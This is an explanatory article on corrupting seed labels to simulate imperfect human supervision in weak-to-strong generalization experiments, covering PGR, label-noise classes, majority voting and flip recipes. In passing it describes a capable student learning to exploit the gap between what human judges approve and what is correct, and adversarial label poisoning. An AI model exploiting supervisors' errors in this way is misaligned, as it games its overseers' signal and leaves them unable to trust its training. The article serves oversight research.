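# Choosing how to corrupt seed data when simulating imperfect human supervision

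## The experiment and the four ways to imitate human error

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from labelled examples, such as e-mails marked as spam, statements marked as true, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. The labelled examples from which training starts are the *seed data*. The person or system that supplies the labels is the *supervisor*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*. Supervisors are usually people, who make mistakes, so seed data contain wrong labels. To measure how wrong labels affect a student, researchers take a task whose correct answers they already have, deliberately corrupt some of the labels, train the student on them all and score it against the correct answers. The score depends on how many labels they corrupt and which ones.

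### Why spoil good data

Interest in these experiments comes largely from tasks that people cannot label reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could say with confidence whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that breadth is also a problem, because even the best experts know only one narrow area and cannot judge work that draws on several.

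An experiment on such a task would have the bad labels the researcher wants, but without correct answers nobody could tell how bad they were or whether the student had done any better. A task with known answers solves that problem, but its labels are too good, so the researcher corrupts them deliberately. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from another AI developer, proposes testbeds that also start with a student model and a correct training signal.

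(Real people could supply the bad labels instead. Burns and colleagues mention third-graders as a source that somebody might try. But they also count it as an advantage of their own set-up that it needs no human participants, since that makes each round of experiments fast.)

It is harder to decide what the damage should look like. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, lists reasons why human judges bring systematic error into training, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. A *systematic error* is one that you could predict from the example, so it recurs on similar examples. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that detect wrong labels, adds more ordinary causes: labellers who lack expertise, quirks in the labelling guidelines, and crowd workers who game the system to earn more. These causes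 probably don't all produce the same pattern of wrong labels.

### The procedure

The experiment has five steps.

1. Split the data. One part becomes the seed data. Another stays back, with its correct answers, for scoring. If the supervisor is going to be a weaker model, it needs a third part to learn from, because its answers to questions it has already trained on would be too accurate. Burns and colleagues train their weak supervisors on correct labels and then collect their predictions on fresh examples.
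2. Corrupt the labels of the seed part. The questions themselves stay as they were. The share of seed labels that are now wrong is the *error rate*.
3. Train the student on the corrupted seed data.
4. Train a second copy of the same student on the same questions with clean labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, which Burns and colleagues gloss as "everything the strong model knows".
5. Score both copies on the held-out questions against the *clean ground truth*, meaning the correct answers that neither copy saw in training.

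The researcher also has to score the supervisor. If the supervisor is a weaker model, it can answer the held-out questions. A corruption rule only alters existing labels, so the researcher either applies the same rule to the held-out labels or uses one minus the error rate as the score.

Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

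Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points over its supervisor, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the bad labels did not lower its score. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, small changes in the student's score move PGR a lot. If the ceiling were 72%, one extra point for the student would move PGR by 0.5, so it helps to ask for the three raw scores whenever somebody reports a PGR.

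Two problems can spoil the measurement whichever errors the researcher chooses. First, the "clean" answers may contain mistakes. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that, averaged over ten widely used benchmark datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong, and such mistakes in the held-out set distort all three scores. Second, the clean answers can influence the choice of training method. A researcher who tries twenty methods and keeps the one with the best clean score has used information that no supervisor would have on a task beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process until the end.

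### One example, four sets of mistakes

Take seed data of 10,000 true-or-false science questions, 2,000 of them with the wrong label. The error rate is 20% and the supervisor's score is 80%, so a student has to get above 80% on the held-out questions to have outgrown its teacher. (The 20% is a round number for the sake of the example. For scale, Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, put the usual error rate of experts who sort spam from real mail at 3% to 7%.) Which 2,000 labels are wrong depends on the stand-in for human error:

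- With *random flips*, a random number generator picks the 2,000, so an easy question about photosynthesis is as likely to carry a wrong label as a hard one about entropy.
- With *labels from a weaker model*, a small model answers all 10,000 questions and the 2,000 are the ones it gets wrong, perhaps mostly questions that take two steps of reasoning.
- With a *human-like error*, the 2,000 are questions where a common misconception leads to the wrong answer, such as the belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun.
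- With *adversarial errors*, somebody who knows the student and its training method searches for the 2,000 reversals that will lower its held-out score the most.

All four versions have the same error rate, so a paper that reported only "20% label noise" would not distinguish them. Two sources of labels with the same error rate can still affect training differently, depending on whether their errors are concentrated where the model already fails. For this reason, *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves at test time, reports more than the raw error rate.

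The effect of where errors fall is easiest to see when an adversary places them. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) works through a case where the examples fall into groups, every example in a group has the same correct label, and the learner picks the more common label in each group. An adversary can then make the learner get a whole group wrong by reversing slightly more than half of its labels. If our science questions came in groups like that, 2,000 well-placed reversals could mislead the student about nearly 4,000 questions. The student would score little more than 60%, even though 80% of the labels were correct. Real questions rarely group so neatly, and students rarely follow such a simple rule, so I would read this as an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

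### The classes of label noise

Statisticians classify label errors by what their probability depends on. The standard scheme comes from Frénay and Verleysen, who adapted it from work on missing data. Let $X$ be the features of an example (here, the content of the question), $Y$ its correct label, and $E = 1$ the event that the label is wrong.

- Noisy completely at random (NCAR): $P(E=1 \mid X, Y) = p$. The error is independent of everything, and every label has the same chance of being wrong. If there are more than two possible labels, the usual recipe tosses a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong and then rolls a fair die to choose among the wrong ones. With two labels, $p = 1/2$ makes the data worthless.
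- Noisy at random (NAR): $P(E=1 \mid X, Y) = p(Y)$. The error depends on the correct class. In a medical study, for instance, the patients may get a biopsy while the healthy controls get a cheaper and less accurate test, which leaves more wrong labels among the controls.
- Noisy not at random (NNAR): $P(E=1 \mid X, Y) = p(X, Y)$. The error depends on the individual example. Labellers slip more often on cases near the boundary between two classes, and on rare cases where they have little experience to go on.

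NCAR is a special case of NAR, which is a special case of NNAR. The names are misleading, since an NNAR error can still involve chance, but researchers still use them.

Random flips are NCAR, with $p = 0.2$ for every question. Labels from a weaker model and human-like errors are both NNAR, and the science example is an extreme case. Once the researcher has chosen the weaker model or the misconception, $p(X, Y)$ is 1 for 2,000 questions and 0 for the other 8,000, so 20% is only the average across all 10,000. Frénay and Verleysen warn that this average can be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in some region. Burns and colleagues likewise describe their weak models' errors as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

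None of the four kinds fits naturally into the middle class, NAR. An experimenter can produce NAR noise by flipping "true" and "false" labels at different rates. For example, if half of the 10,000 statements are false and all 2,000 mistakes are false statements marked "true", then 40% of the false statements have the wrong label and none of the true ones do.

Human error doesn't fit a single category in the scheme either. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) divides crowd workers' mistakes into random slips, which are NCAR and probably easy to fix, and errors on examples that people find difficult, which are NNAR and seem harder to fix.

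Adversarial errors fit these categories worst. Frénay and Verleysen leave them out of their survey because they treat label noise as a random process with independent errors, whereas an adversary coordinates them. Diochnos includes adversarial errors by redefining the categories. He puts random errors that depend on the example under NAR and reserves NNAR for adversaries. He also distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples an adversary may tamper with, from *poisoning*, where the adversary has a budget and picks the examples. The adversary in the science example is a poisoner in this sense, since it picks all 2,000 questions.

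| Kind of error | Class in Frénay and Verleysen's scheme | Class in Diochnos's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | NCAR | NCAR |
| Labels from a weaker model | NNAR | NAR |
| Human-like errors | NNAR | NAR |
| Adversarial errors | Outside the survey's scope | NNAR if chance picks the examples, poisoning if the adversary does |

Diochnos says that the three-way split is not universally accepted. A method claimed to withstand "NNAR noise" may therefore have been tested against errors on hard questions or errors chosen by an adversary, and you can tell which only from the description of the corruption.

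### What the choice of errors has to settle

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, note that very few real datasets come with their mistakes identified, so experimenters add artificial ones. Frénay and Verleysen found that most studies add NCAR noise, which is the easy option. Neither survey settles which kind of noise is most realistic. The later benchmark by Goswami and colleagues includes uniform and class-dependent flips, along with newer rules that draw on the separate labels of several annotators and so are at least based on labels people gave.

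Moving up a class does not by itself make the errors more like human ones. One recipe in Frénay and Verleysen's survey picks two features of the data at random and makes the chance of a wrong label depend on which quadrant the example falls in. This produces NNAR noise, but people don't make mistakes that way. The experimenter still has to ask whether the errors resemble those people would make on the task. For labels from a weaker model, the answer is uncertain. Burns and colleagues found that students regularly outperformed the weak models that taught them, but they caution that the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from those of humans supervising a superhuman model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related concern that AI systems doing safety research are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones.

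No stand-in will match human error perfectly, so it also matters whether the mismatch raises or lowers the result. Burns and colleagues suspect that theirs raises it. A future model will probably have a detailed internal picture of human behaviour, including human mistakes, and could easily learn to reproduce those mistakes. Their own students may have had no comparable picture of how a small language model goes wrong, so imitation was perhaps easier for them to avoid. Anthropic describes a similar bad case, in which a student that can model the gap between what human judges approve and what is correct may learn to exploit that gap. If a corruption is easier on the student than people's errors would be, a high PGR may be due more to the corruption than to the student. A corruption at least as harsh as people's errors is the *conservative* choice, because it makes a success safer to believe,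 though a failure then proves less.

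## Why random errors average away and systematic errors do not

A student fits one rule to many labels, so wrong labels distort that rule only if correct labels on similar examples don't outnumber them. Random flips are usually outnumbered, but systematic errors often aren't, because they fall on similar examples together.

### What random flips do to the best answer

Let $\eta$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is "true" in a group of science questions that look alike to the student. If the student can work out exactly what each question asks, $\eta$ is 0 or 1 in every group. If it can't, some groups will be mixed, for example with $\eta = 0.6$. In both cases, the student gets the most answers right by answering "true" when $\eta$ is above one half and "false" when it is below.

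Now let a random number generator flip each label with probability $h$. A question ends up with the label "true" if its correct answer is "true" and the generator left it alone, or if its correct answer is "false" and the generator flipped it. The share of "true" labels in the corrupted data is therefore

$$\tilde\eta = (1-h)\,\eta + h\,(1-\eta)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

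$$\tilde\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2h)\left(\eta - \tfrac12\right)$$

While $h$ is below one half, $1-2h$ is positive, so $\tilde\eta$ lies on the same side of one half as $\eta$ and the best answer to every question stays the same. Flips at 20% only shrink the distance from one half to 0.6 of what it was. A share of 1 becomes 0.8, and a share of 0.6 becomes 0.56. (The student's confidence does suffer. It will learn to give an 80% chance to statements that are certainly true, so an experimenter who scores probabilities instead of answers will see a loss.)

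Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, reach the same conclusion by comparing whole rules. Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past luggage searches, a few of which gave the wrong verdict. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a share $d$ of all cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

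$$d(1-h) + (1-d)h = h + d(1-2h)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with a share $h$ of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that gets 10% of questions wrong disagrees with 26%. A student that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will pick the correct one if it has enough labels to tell 20% from 26%.

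The lowest disagreement rate among the rules is also an estimate of $h$, so a learner whose candidate rules include the correct one can estimate how noisy its labels are without seeing any clean ones.

### The price in data

In that example, the flips narrowed the gap between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 6. A share measured on $n$ labels varies by chance, and the variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The student therefore needs about $1/(1-2h)^2$ times as many labels to detect a gap $1-2h$ times as wide with the same certainty.

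| Flip rate | Labels needed, as a multiple of clean labels | What 10,000 labels are worth in clean ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 100 | 100 |

The factor $1/(1-2h)^2$ appears in Angluin and Laird's count of the examples a learner needs to estimate an unknown flip rate. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives a bound on the student's error that leads to the same factor. One term of the bound grows as $1/(1-2h)$ and, for most standard kinds of student, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of examples $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2h)^2$ to keep that term constant.

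These multiples are rough because they come from bounds that allow for unfavourable cases. They are more useful for comparing two flip rates than for deciding how much data to buy.

Even so, the last column gives a reason to be cautious about a high PGR under random flips. If a student needs only 400 clean labels to learn a task, then 10,000 labels with 40% flipped should bring it close to its strong ceiling. The PGR would be near 1, mostly because the seed dataset was larger than the task required.

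### Five raters and a vote

The difference between random and systematic errors is clearest when several people label the same item. Suppose five raters each get 20% of the items wrong, and the majority label goes into the seed data.

If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong on the same item. The chance of that is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

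so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If all five share the same misconceptions and get the same items wrong, every vote is unanimous and the error rate stays at 20%.

Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose every rater gets the same 10% of items wrong and their remaining errors are independent. Each rater's overall error rate is 20% if they get one in nine of the other items wrong, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac19 = 0.2$. The majority is then wrong on 1.2% of those other items, so its overall error rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0115$, or 11.0%. Voting removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

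| Panel | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 10% of items fool everyone, the rest independent | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| The same errors for everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each rater is equally accurate in all three rows, so scoring raters one at a time can't distinguish the panels. How often they disagree helps a little, but it can also mislead. Two raters from the middle row disagree on 17.8% of the items. Anyone who assumed their errors were independent would calculate that each is wrong about 10% of the time. That is half the true rate, because the items that every rater gets wrong produce no disagreement.

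### From raters to similar questions

Seed data often have only one label per question, so the student pools labels from similar questions instead of relying on a panel. A nearest-neighbour student does this explicitly, by looking up the seed questions most similar to a new one. Suppose similar questions have the same correct answer and 20% of the labels are randomly flipped. If the student copies the label of the closest question, it is wrong 20% of the time. If it takes the majority label of the closest five, it is wrong 5.8% of the time, the same as the panel. A neural network pools labels implicitly, because many examples adjust the same weights and labels on similar questions push those weights in the same direction or cancel out.

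Now suppose that 50 of the science questions depend on why summer is warm. Random flips at 20% would make about ten of the labels wrong, and the forty correct labels would outweigh them. The belief that the Earth is nearest the Sun in summer could make all 50 wrong. The formula for $\tilde\eta$ still holds within each kind of question, with $h$ as the error rate on that kind. If all 50 labels are wrong, $h = 1$ for the summer questions, so $1-2h = -1$. These labels are as consistent as clean ones, but they support the wrong answer, and adding more of them makes the student more confident in it.

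Few misconceptions are that complete. If this one made 40% of the labels on questions about summer wrong, with no pattern the student could predict, most labels would still be right and the student could correct the rest. At 60%, most labels would be wrong, and the student might get every question about summer wrong and do worse on the topic than its supervisor.

The error rate has to stay below one half on each kind of question, not just on average. Angluin and Laird show this with a task with two kinds of example. The first makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate, but a rule that is wrong only on the first kind disagrees with 47.2%. A student that minimises disagreements will therefore choose the wrong rule, however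 much data it has. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) states the general conclusion in its title.

### Systematic for one student, random for another

What counts as a "similar question" depends on the student, and so does the line between random and systematic errors.

A computer's random number generator calculates its output from a starting number, so anyone with that number and the order of the questions could predict every "random" flip. The flips still count as random because nothing in the questions would help a student predict them.

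The *imitability* of a supervisor's errors is how easily a given student can learn to reproduce them, and a more capable student may find the same errors easier to imitate. Suppose tired labellers misread every statement with a double negative. If a small student has no internal feature that represents double negatives, it can't distinguish these statements from similar ones that were labelled correctly, so the correct labels mostly outweigh the errors. A larger student that does represent double negatives can learn to reverse its answer whenever one appears. That would lower its score against the ground truth but raise its score on the training labels, which are the only labels it has.

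This also undermines the trick for estimating the noise rate. If one of the student's possible rules reproduces all of the supervisor's errors, that rule agrees with every label, so the estimated error rate is zero.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what a simple kind of student inherits. Its features are fixed, and training only chooses a weight for each, so anything it can learn is a weighted sum of those features. The labels are numbers, and training minimises the average squared difference between the student's answers and the labels. Let $f$ be the correct answers and $e$ the supervisor's errors, so that the student trains on $f + e$. Then split the errors into two parts:

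- $Pe$ is the closest approximation to $e$ that the student could produce with its features. ($P$ stands for projection, as when an object casts a shadow on a flat surface.)
- $Qe$ is the remainder, which no choice of weights can reproduce even in part.

With $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average squared size of a quantity, the result is

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = A + \|Pe\|^2$$

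Here $A$ is the error the student would have after training on clean labels. It corresponds to the strong ceiling, except that lower is better for errors. The student inherits all of $Pe$ and none of $Qe$, and it beats its supervisor exactly when $\|Qe\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In both, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1, and a student trained on clean labels has an error of 2. In the first case, the student can't represent the large component, so it inherits only the small one and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. In the second, it can represent only the large component, so its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. The first student therefore has a PGR of two thirds and the second a PGR of minus one third, even though a report on the supervisor alone would be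 the same in both cases.

The range is wider still if only the total error is known. A supervisor with a total error of 5 could leave this student with any error from 2 to 7, depending on how much of the 5 the student can represent. Li and Cai simulated many supervisors and ranked them both by their own accuracy and by how well they taught. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure.

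Chance spreads independent random errors evenly over all the patterns that $n$ labels can form. A student with $k$ adjustable weights can reproduce only $k$ independent patterns, so on average it absorbs a share $k/n$ of the squared random error. With 100 weights and 10,000 labels, that share is 1%, and it shrinks as the data grow. The share of a systematic error that the student absorbs does not tend to shrink, because new examples of the same kind have the same error.

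### Reading the gain from the disagreement

If the student leaves some of the supervisor's errors behind, its answers will differ from the labels that it trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared difference between the two the *misfit*, and prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

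The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. For the linear student described above, the improvement is exactly the misfit, because the clean answers, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers form a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras's theorem applies to the squared distances between them.

The inequality requires the loss to be squared error. The set of answers that the student could learn must be *convex*, meaning that any blend of two answers in the set is also in the set. The set must also contain the correct answers, so that $A$ is zero, and training must find the best fit to unlimited data. A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms, which vanish as the student's features improve and the amount of data grows.

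In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They then trained a 12-layer transformer, a type of neural network, to predict properties of molecules, using labels from much smaller transformers. The gain again followed the misfit closely, but in one dataset (on how readily molecules dissolve in fat) it fell short for all eight supervisors, by between 0.04 and 0.17, where student errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. Even there, the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and the misfit was the best of the eight.

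Disagreement with the supervisor is not a good sign in itself. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened with the original roles when they reduced the data used to learn both networks' features, from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With less data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one that supervised it.

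You need the clean ground truth to tell whether a student has lower error than its supervisor, because the predictions can be the same either way. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same questions, supervisor labels and trained student, so the misfit between student and supervisor is 1 in both. The correct answers differ, so the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other.

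It is uncertain how far these results carry over to large language models. Li and Cai's result covers squared loss and linear learners, including some trained with a penalty on large weights or stopped early. It does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the features, and all their experiments are synthetic. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the link between misfit and gain to cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, but again assume that the set of models a network can learn is convex. That assumption fails in most practical cases, so they also study blends of $k$ student models, for which an extra error term disappears as $k$ grows. The nearest experimental counterpart to a linear learner is the linear-probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, which compares types of error.

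Systematic errors don't always do harm, even to linear learners. If training halves every answer, as a crude stand-in for a penalty on large weights, a student given the correct answer of 1 learns 0.5. If the supervisor exaggerates and gives 2, the student learns 1, which is right. Li and Cai use this case to show that training on clean labels doesn't always produce the lowest error, so a PGR slightly above 1 doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug in the code.

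### When random errors fail to average away

Random flips are the mildest of the four kinds of corruption as long as the student can average over them. An adversary who chooses where the errors go can do serious harm at far lower error rates. But independent random flips can also do lasting damage under some conditions.

Random errors most often fail to average away when there is too little data on some kind of question. A set of 10,000 questions may contain only three about tides. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being flipped, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 10.4%, and the student would then learn the wrong answer, just as it would from a systematic error. With eleven questions about tides, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 1.2%. Errors in a large seed set can therefore average away on common topics but persist on rare ones, and an overall accuracy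 figure will hide the difference.

Memorisation also stops random errors from averaging away. A student that stores each question's label separately has no labels to pool, like the nearest-neighbour student that copies a single label. In the linear case, a student with as many weights as labels has $k = n$ and can fit all of the random error. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, the number of labels their method requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. A student flexible enough to produce every possible labelling of $n$ true-or-false questions has $2^n$ rules to choose from. The logarithm of $2^n$ is proportional to $n$, so the requirement grows as fast as the data and is never met. Large neural networks can memorise, and how much they do so depends on how long and how hard the experimenter trains them.

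Averaging takes many more raters as the flip rate approaches one half. A majority vote of five raters who are each wrong 20% of the time has an error rate of 5.8%. If each rater is wrong 40% of the time, matching that takes about 60 raters. When the flip rate $h$ exceeds 50%, the factor $1-2h$ is negative, and the student learns the opposite of the truth.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the effect of label flips also depends on which wrong answers they produce. Suppose a question has four options and 60% of its labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, each gets 20% of the labels and the correct option keeps 40%, so the student can still find it. If the errors all go to one wrong option, that option gets 60% and becomes the most common label. With $c$ options and evenly spread errors, the correct option remains the most common label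 until the error rate reaches $(c-1)/c$, which is 75% for four options. If all the errors go to one wrong option, the limit is 50%. A flip rate for a multiple-choice task therefore means little unless the paper also reports how the generator chose the wrong answers.

The last exception is unequal flip rates. Let $a$ be the chance that a "true" label becomes "false", and $b$ the chance that a "false" label becomes "true". As long as $a + b$ is below 1, Natarajan and colleagues show that the best rule for predicting the corrupted labels answers "true" when

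$$\eta > \frac{\tfrac12 - b}{1 - a - b}$$

Equal error rates bring the threshold back to one half. In the earlier case, 40% of the false statements have the label "true" and every true statement has the right label, so $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$, and the threshold drops to one sixth. The student still gets clearly true and clearly false statements right, because 0 is below the threshold and 1 is above it. But in a mixed group where 30% of the statements are true, the best answer is "false", while 58% of the labels will be "true" and the student will follow them. More data won't help, because the labels train the student to use the wrong threshold.

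Natarajan and colleagues correct this by giving the two labels different weights in training. In this example, a mistake on a statement labelled "false" should count 0.7 and a mistake on one labelled "true" should count 0.3, because here a "false" label is always right. They report more than 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. The experimenter can tune the single weight without knowing the two flip rates, but the method assumes that errors depend only on the correct class. A student that uses the correction on class-dependent flips therefore starts with an accurate description of its supervisor's mistakes, which nobody could provide for real human errors on a task beyond human ability.

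## Random label flips: how to make them and what they can show

Random flips are the easiest of the four stand-ins for human error to make, because an experimenter needs only a correct label and a random number for each one. The experimenter still has to make several choices, and some can affect the student's score as much as the error rate does.

### How many labels to flip, and which ones

An experimenter who wants a 20% error rate on the 10,000 science questions can flip the labels of exactly 2,000 questions chosen at random, or flip each label with probability 0.2. The second method gives 2,000 flips on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 40$, so the count will usually fall between 1,920 and 2,080. That variation hardly matters, but with 100 questions the count would usually fall between 12 and 28, which is wide enough to matter because PGR depends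 on the supervisor's score. Flipping an exact number avoids the problem. Anyone who flips by probability should report the actual number of wrong labels.

Flipping an exact number of labels can still corrupt one class more than another. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, prevent this by corrupting the same share of every class. If half of the science statements are true, that means flipping 1,000 "true" labels and 1,000 "false" ones.

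Error rates can also differ by class. The experimenter fills in a table with one row for each correct class, giving the probability of each label. According to *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021), researchers either design such a table from their own knowledge or estimate it from a small clean sample. Unequal rates shift the threshold at which the student answers "true", which makes results harder to interpret, so equal rates are preferable unless the flips have to match the class balance of another kind of error.

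If the experiment will cover several error rates, it helps to assign each question a random number once and save it. Flipping the labels of the questions with the lowest 20% of numbers, and then the lowest 30%, produces two datasets that share 2,000 errors, with 1,000 more in the second. Any difference between the two runs then comes from the extra errors and not from drawing a new random set.

### When there is no single opposite

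A true-or-false label has only one wrong value. With ten classes there are nine, and the common recipes choose among them differently. Suppose the experimenter selects 20% of the labels in a dataset with equally large classes:

| What happens to a selected label | True error rate, 10 classes | True error rate, 2 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace it with a random wrong class | 20% | 20% |
| Replace it with a random class, possibly the right one | 18% | 10% |
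| Shuffle the selected labels among themselves | about 18% | about 10% |
| Replace it with the next class in a fixed order | 20% | 20% |

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the expected error rate for the second row as $p - p/K$, where $p$ is the share of examples selected and $K$ is the number of classes. This method is common, so a paper that reports "20% corruption" on a two-class task may have used only 10% wrong labels. The method in the last row selects examples at random but gives all the selected examples from a class the same wrong label.

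The first two recipes differ most when applied to every label. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every image of a handwritten digit a random wrong label, their network got only 0.5% of test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Its predictions still contained information about the correct digit, because each wrong label rules out one digit, and among many similar images the correct digit is the only one that never appears as a label. Labels drawn at random from all ten digits don't provide this information.

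Free-text answers are harder to corrupt, because the experimenter also has to decide how wrong the replacement should look. One option is to use another question's answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced "1889", the date of the Eiffel Tower, with "the 10th century", and the French translation of "Swimming at night is dangerous" with a sentence about strawberry season. A student that already knows some French could easily recognise the second replacement as wrong. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) kept the right format by replacing the answer to an addition problem with a random four-digit number. It differed from the correct sum in every digit, so a partly correct addition could not produce it.

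Structured answers can go wrong in several places. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses seven random corruption rules for a dataset of function calls, in which a model has to choose a software tool and fill in its inputs. The rules introduce errors in the inputs, the function names, the tool descriptions and the match between request and call. Some of the corrupted examples have a valid format but the wrong meaning. Changing the tool descriptions alters the question as well as the answer, so an experiment on bad supervision alone should leave that rule out. Whatever rule it uses, a paper should include a few corrupted answers, because the error rate does not show how implausible they are.

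Soft labels give a probability instead of a verdict. Swapping the two probabilities flips the label, turning a 90% chance of "true" into a 10% chance, and leaves the overall spread of confidence unchanged. Giving every correct answer a probability of 0.8 would not simulate a 20% error rate, because the correct answer would still have the higher probability on every question and the data would contain no wrong verdicts.

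### Fixed or redrawn

Training usually passes over the seed data several times. With *fixed* flips, the same questions have the wrong label on every pass. With *redrawn* flips, each pass starts from the clean labels and flips a new random 20% of them.

Redrawing the flips on each pass makes the task much easier. Over ten passes, the student trains on each question's right label eight times on average, and for 96.7% of the questions it trains on the right label more often than the wrong one. With fixed flips, it never trains on the right label for 2,000 of the questions. The difference shrinks with fewer passes, and with a single pass the two procedures are the same.

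Redrawn flips can improve a student. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) redrew the labels at every training step of a small image network, which lowered its error rate on handwritten digits from 0.86% to 0.66%. The flips kept the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Even when 90% of the labels were selected for redrawing at each step, making about 81% of all the labels wrong, the error rate stayed below 2%. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) offers a theoretical reason for the improvement, which is that label noise steers training away from solutions that are very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

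An experimenter who redrew the flips could therefore report a PGR above 1 from a student that had seen the right answer to almost every question. People who label seed data normally give one answer per question and keep to it, so fixed flips are the better model of a supervisor. An experimenter can also easily redraw the flips by accident if the code corrupts labels as it loads them. Saving the corrupted labels to a file before training prevents this.

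### What image networks did with random labels

The classic evidence comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a random label that stayed the same throughout training. Most of their networks learned to reproduce all of these labels, and the rest reproduced nearly all. On new images they scored about 10%, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share corrupted. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

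Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks could learn from data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more randomly labelled ones:

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Approximate share of wrong labels | Score of the best network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
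| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 5 | 83% | 70%, counting an image as right if the correct category is among five guesses |

Rolnick and colleagues made most of the noisy examples by reusing images, so the same image appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones. The repeats probably revealed little about the correct label, even though reusing images resembles redrawing labels. Among 101 labels for one image, the correct label should appear about 11 times and each wrong one about 10 times, and chance alone moves those counts by about 3. The network therefore had to pool many images to find the pattern. Rolnick and colleagues also compared reused images with new ones directly, using 2,500 clean labels from MNIST, and got essentially the same results.

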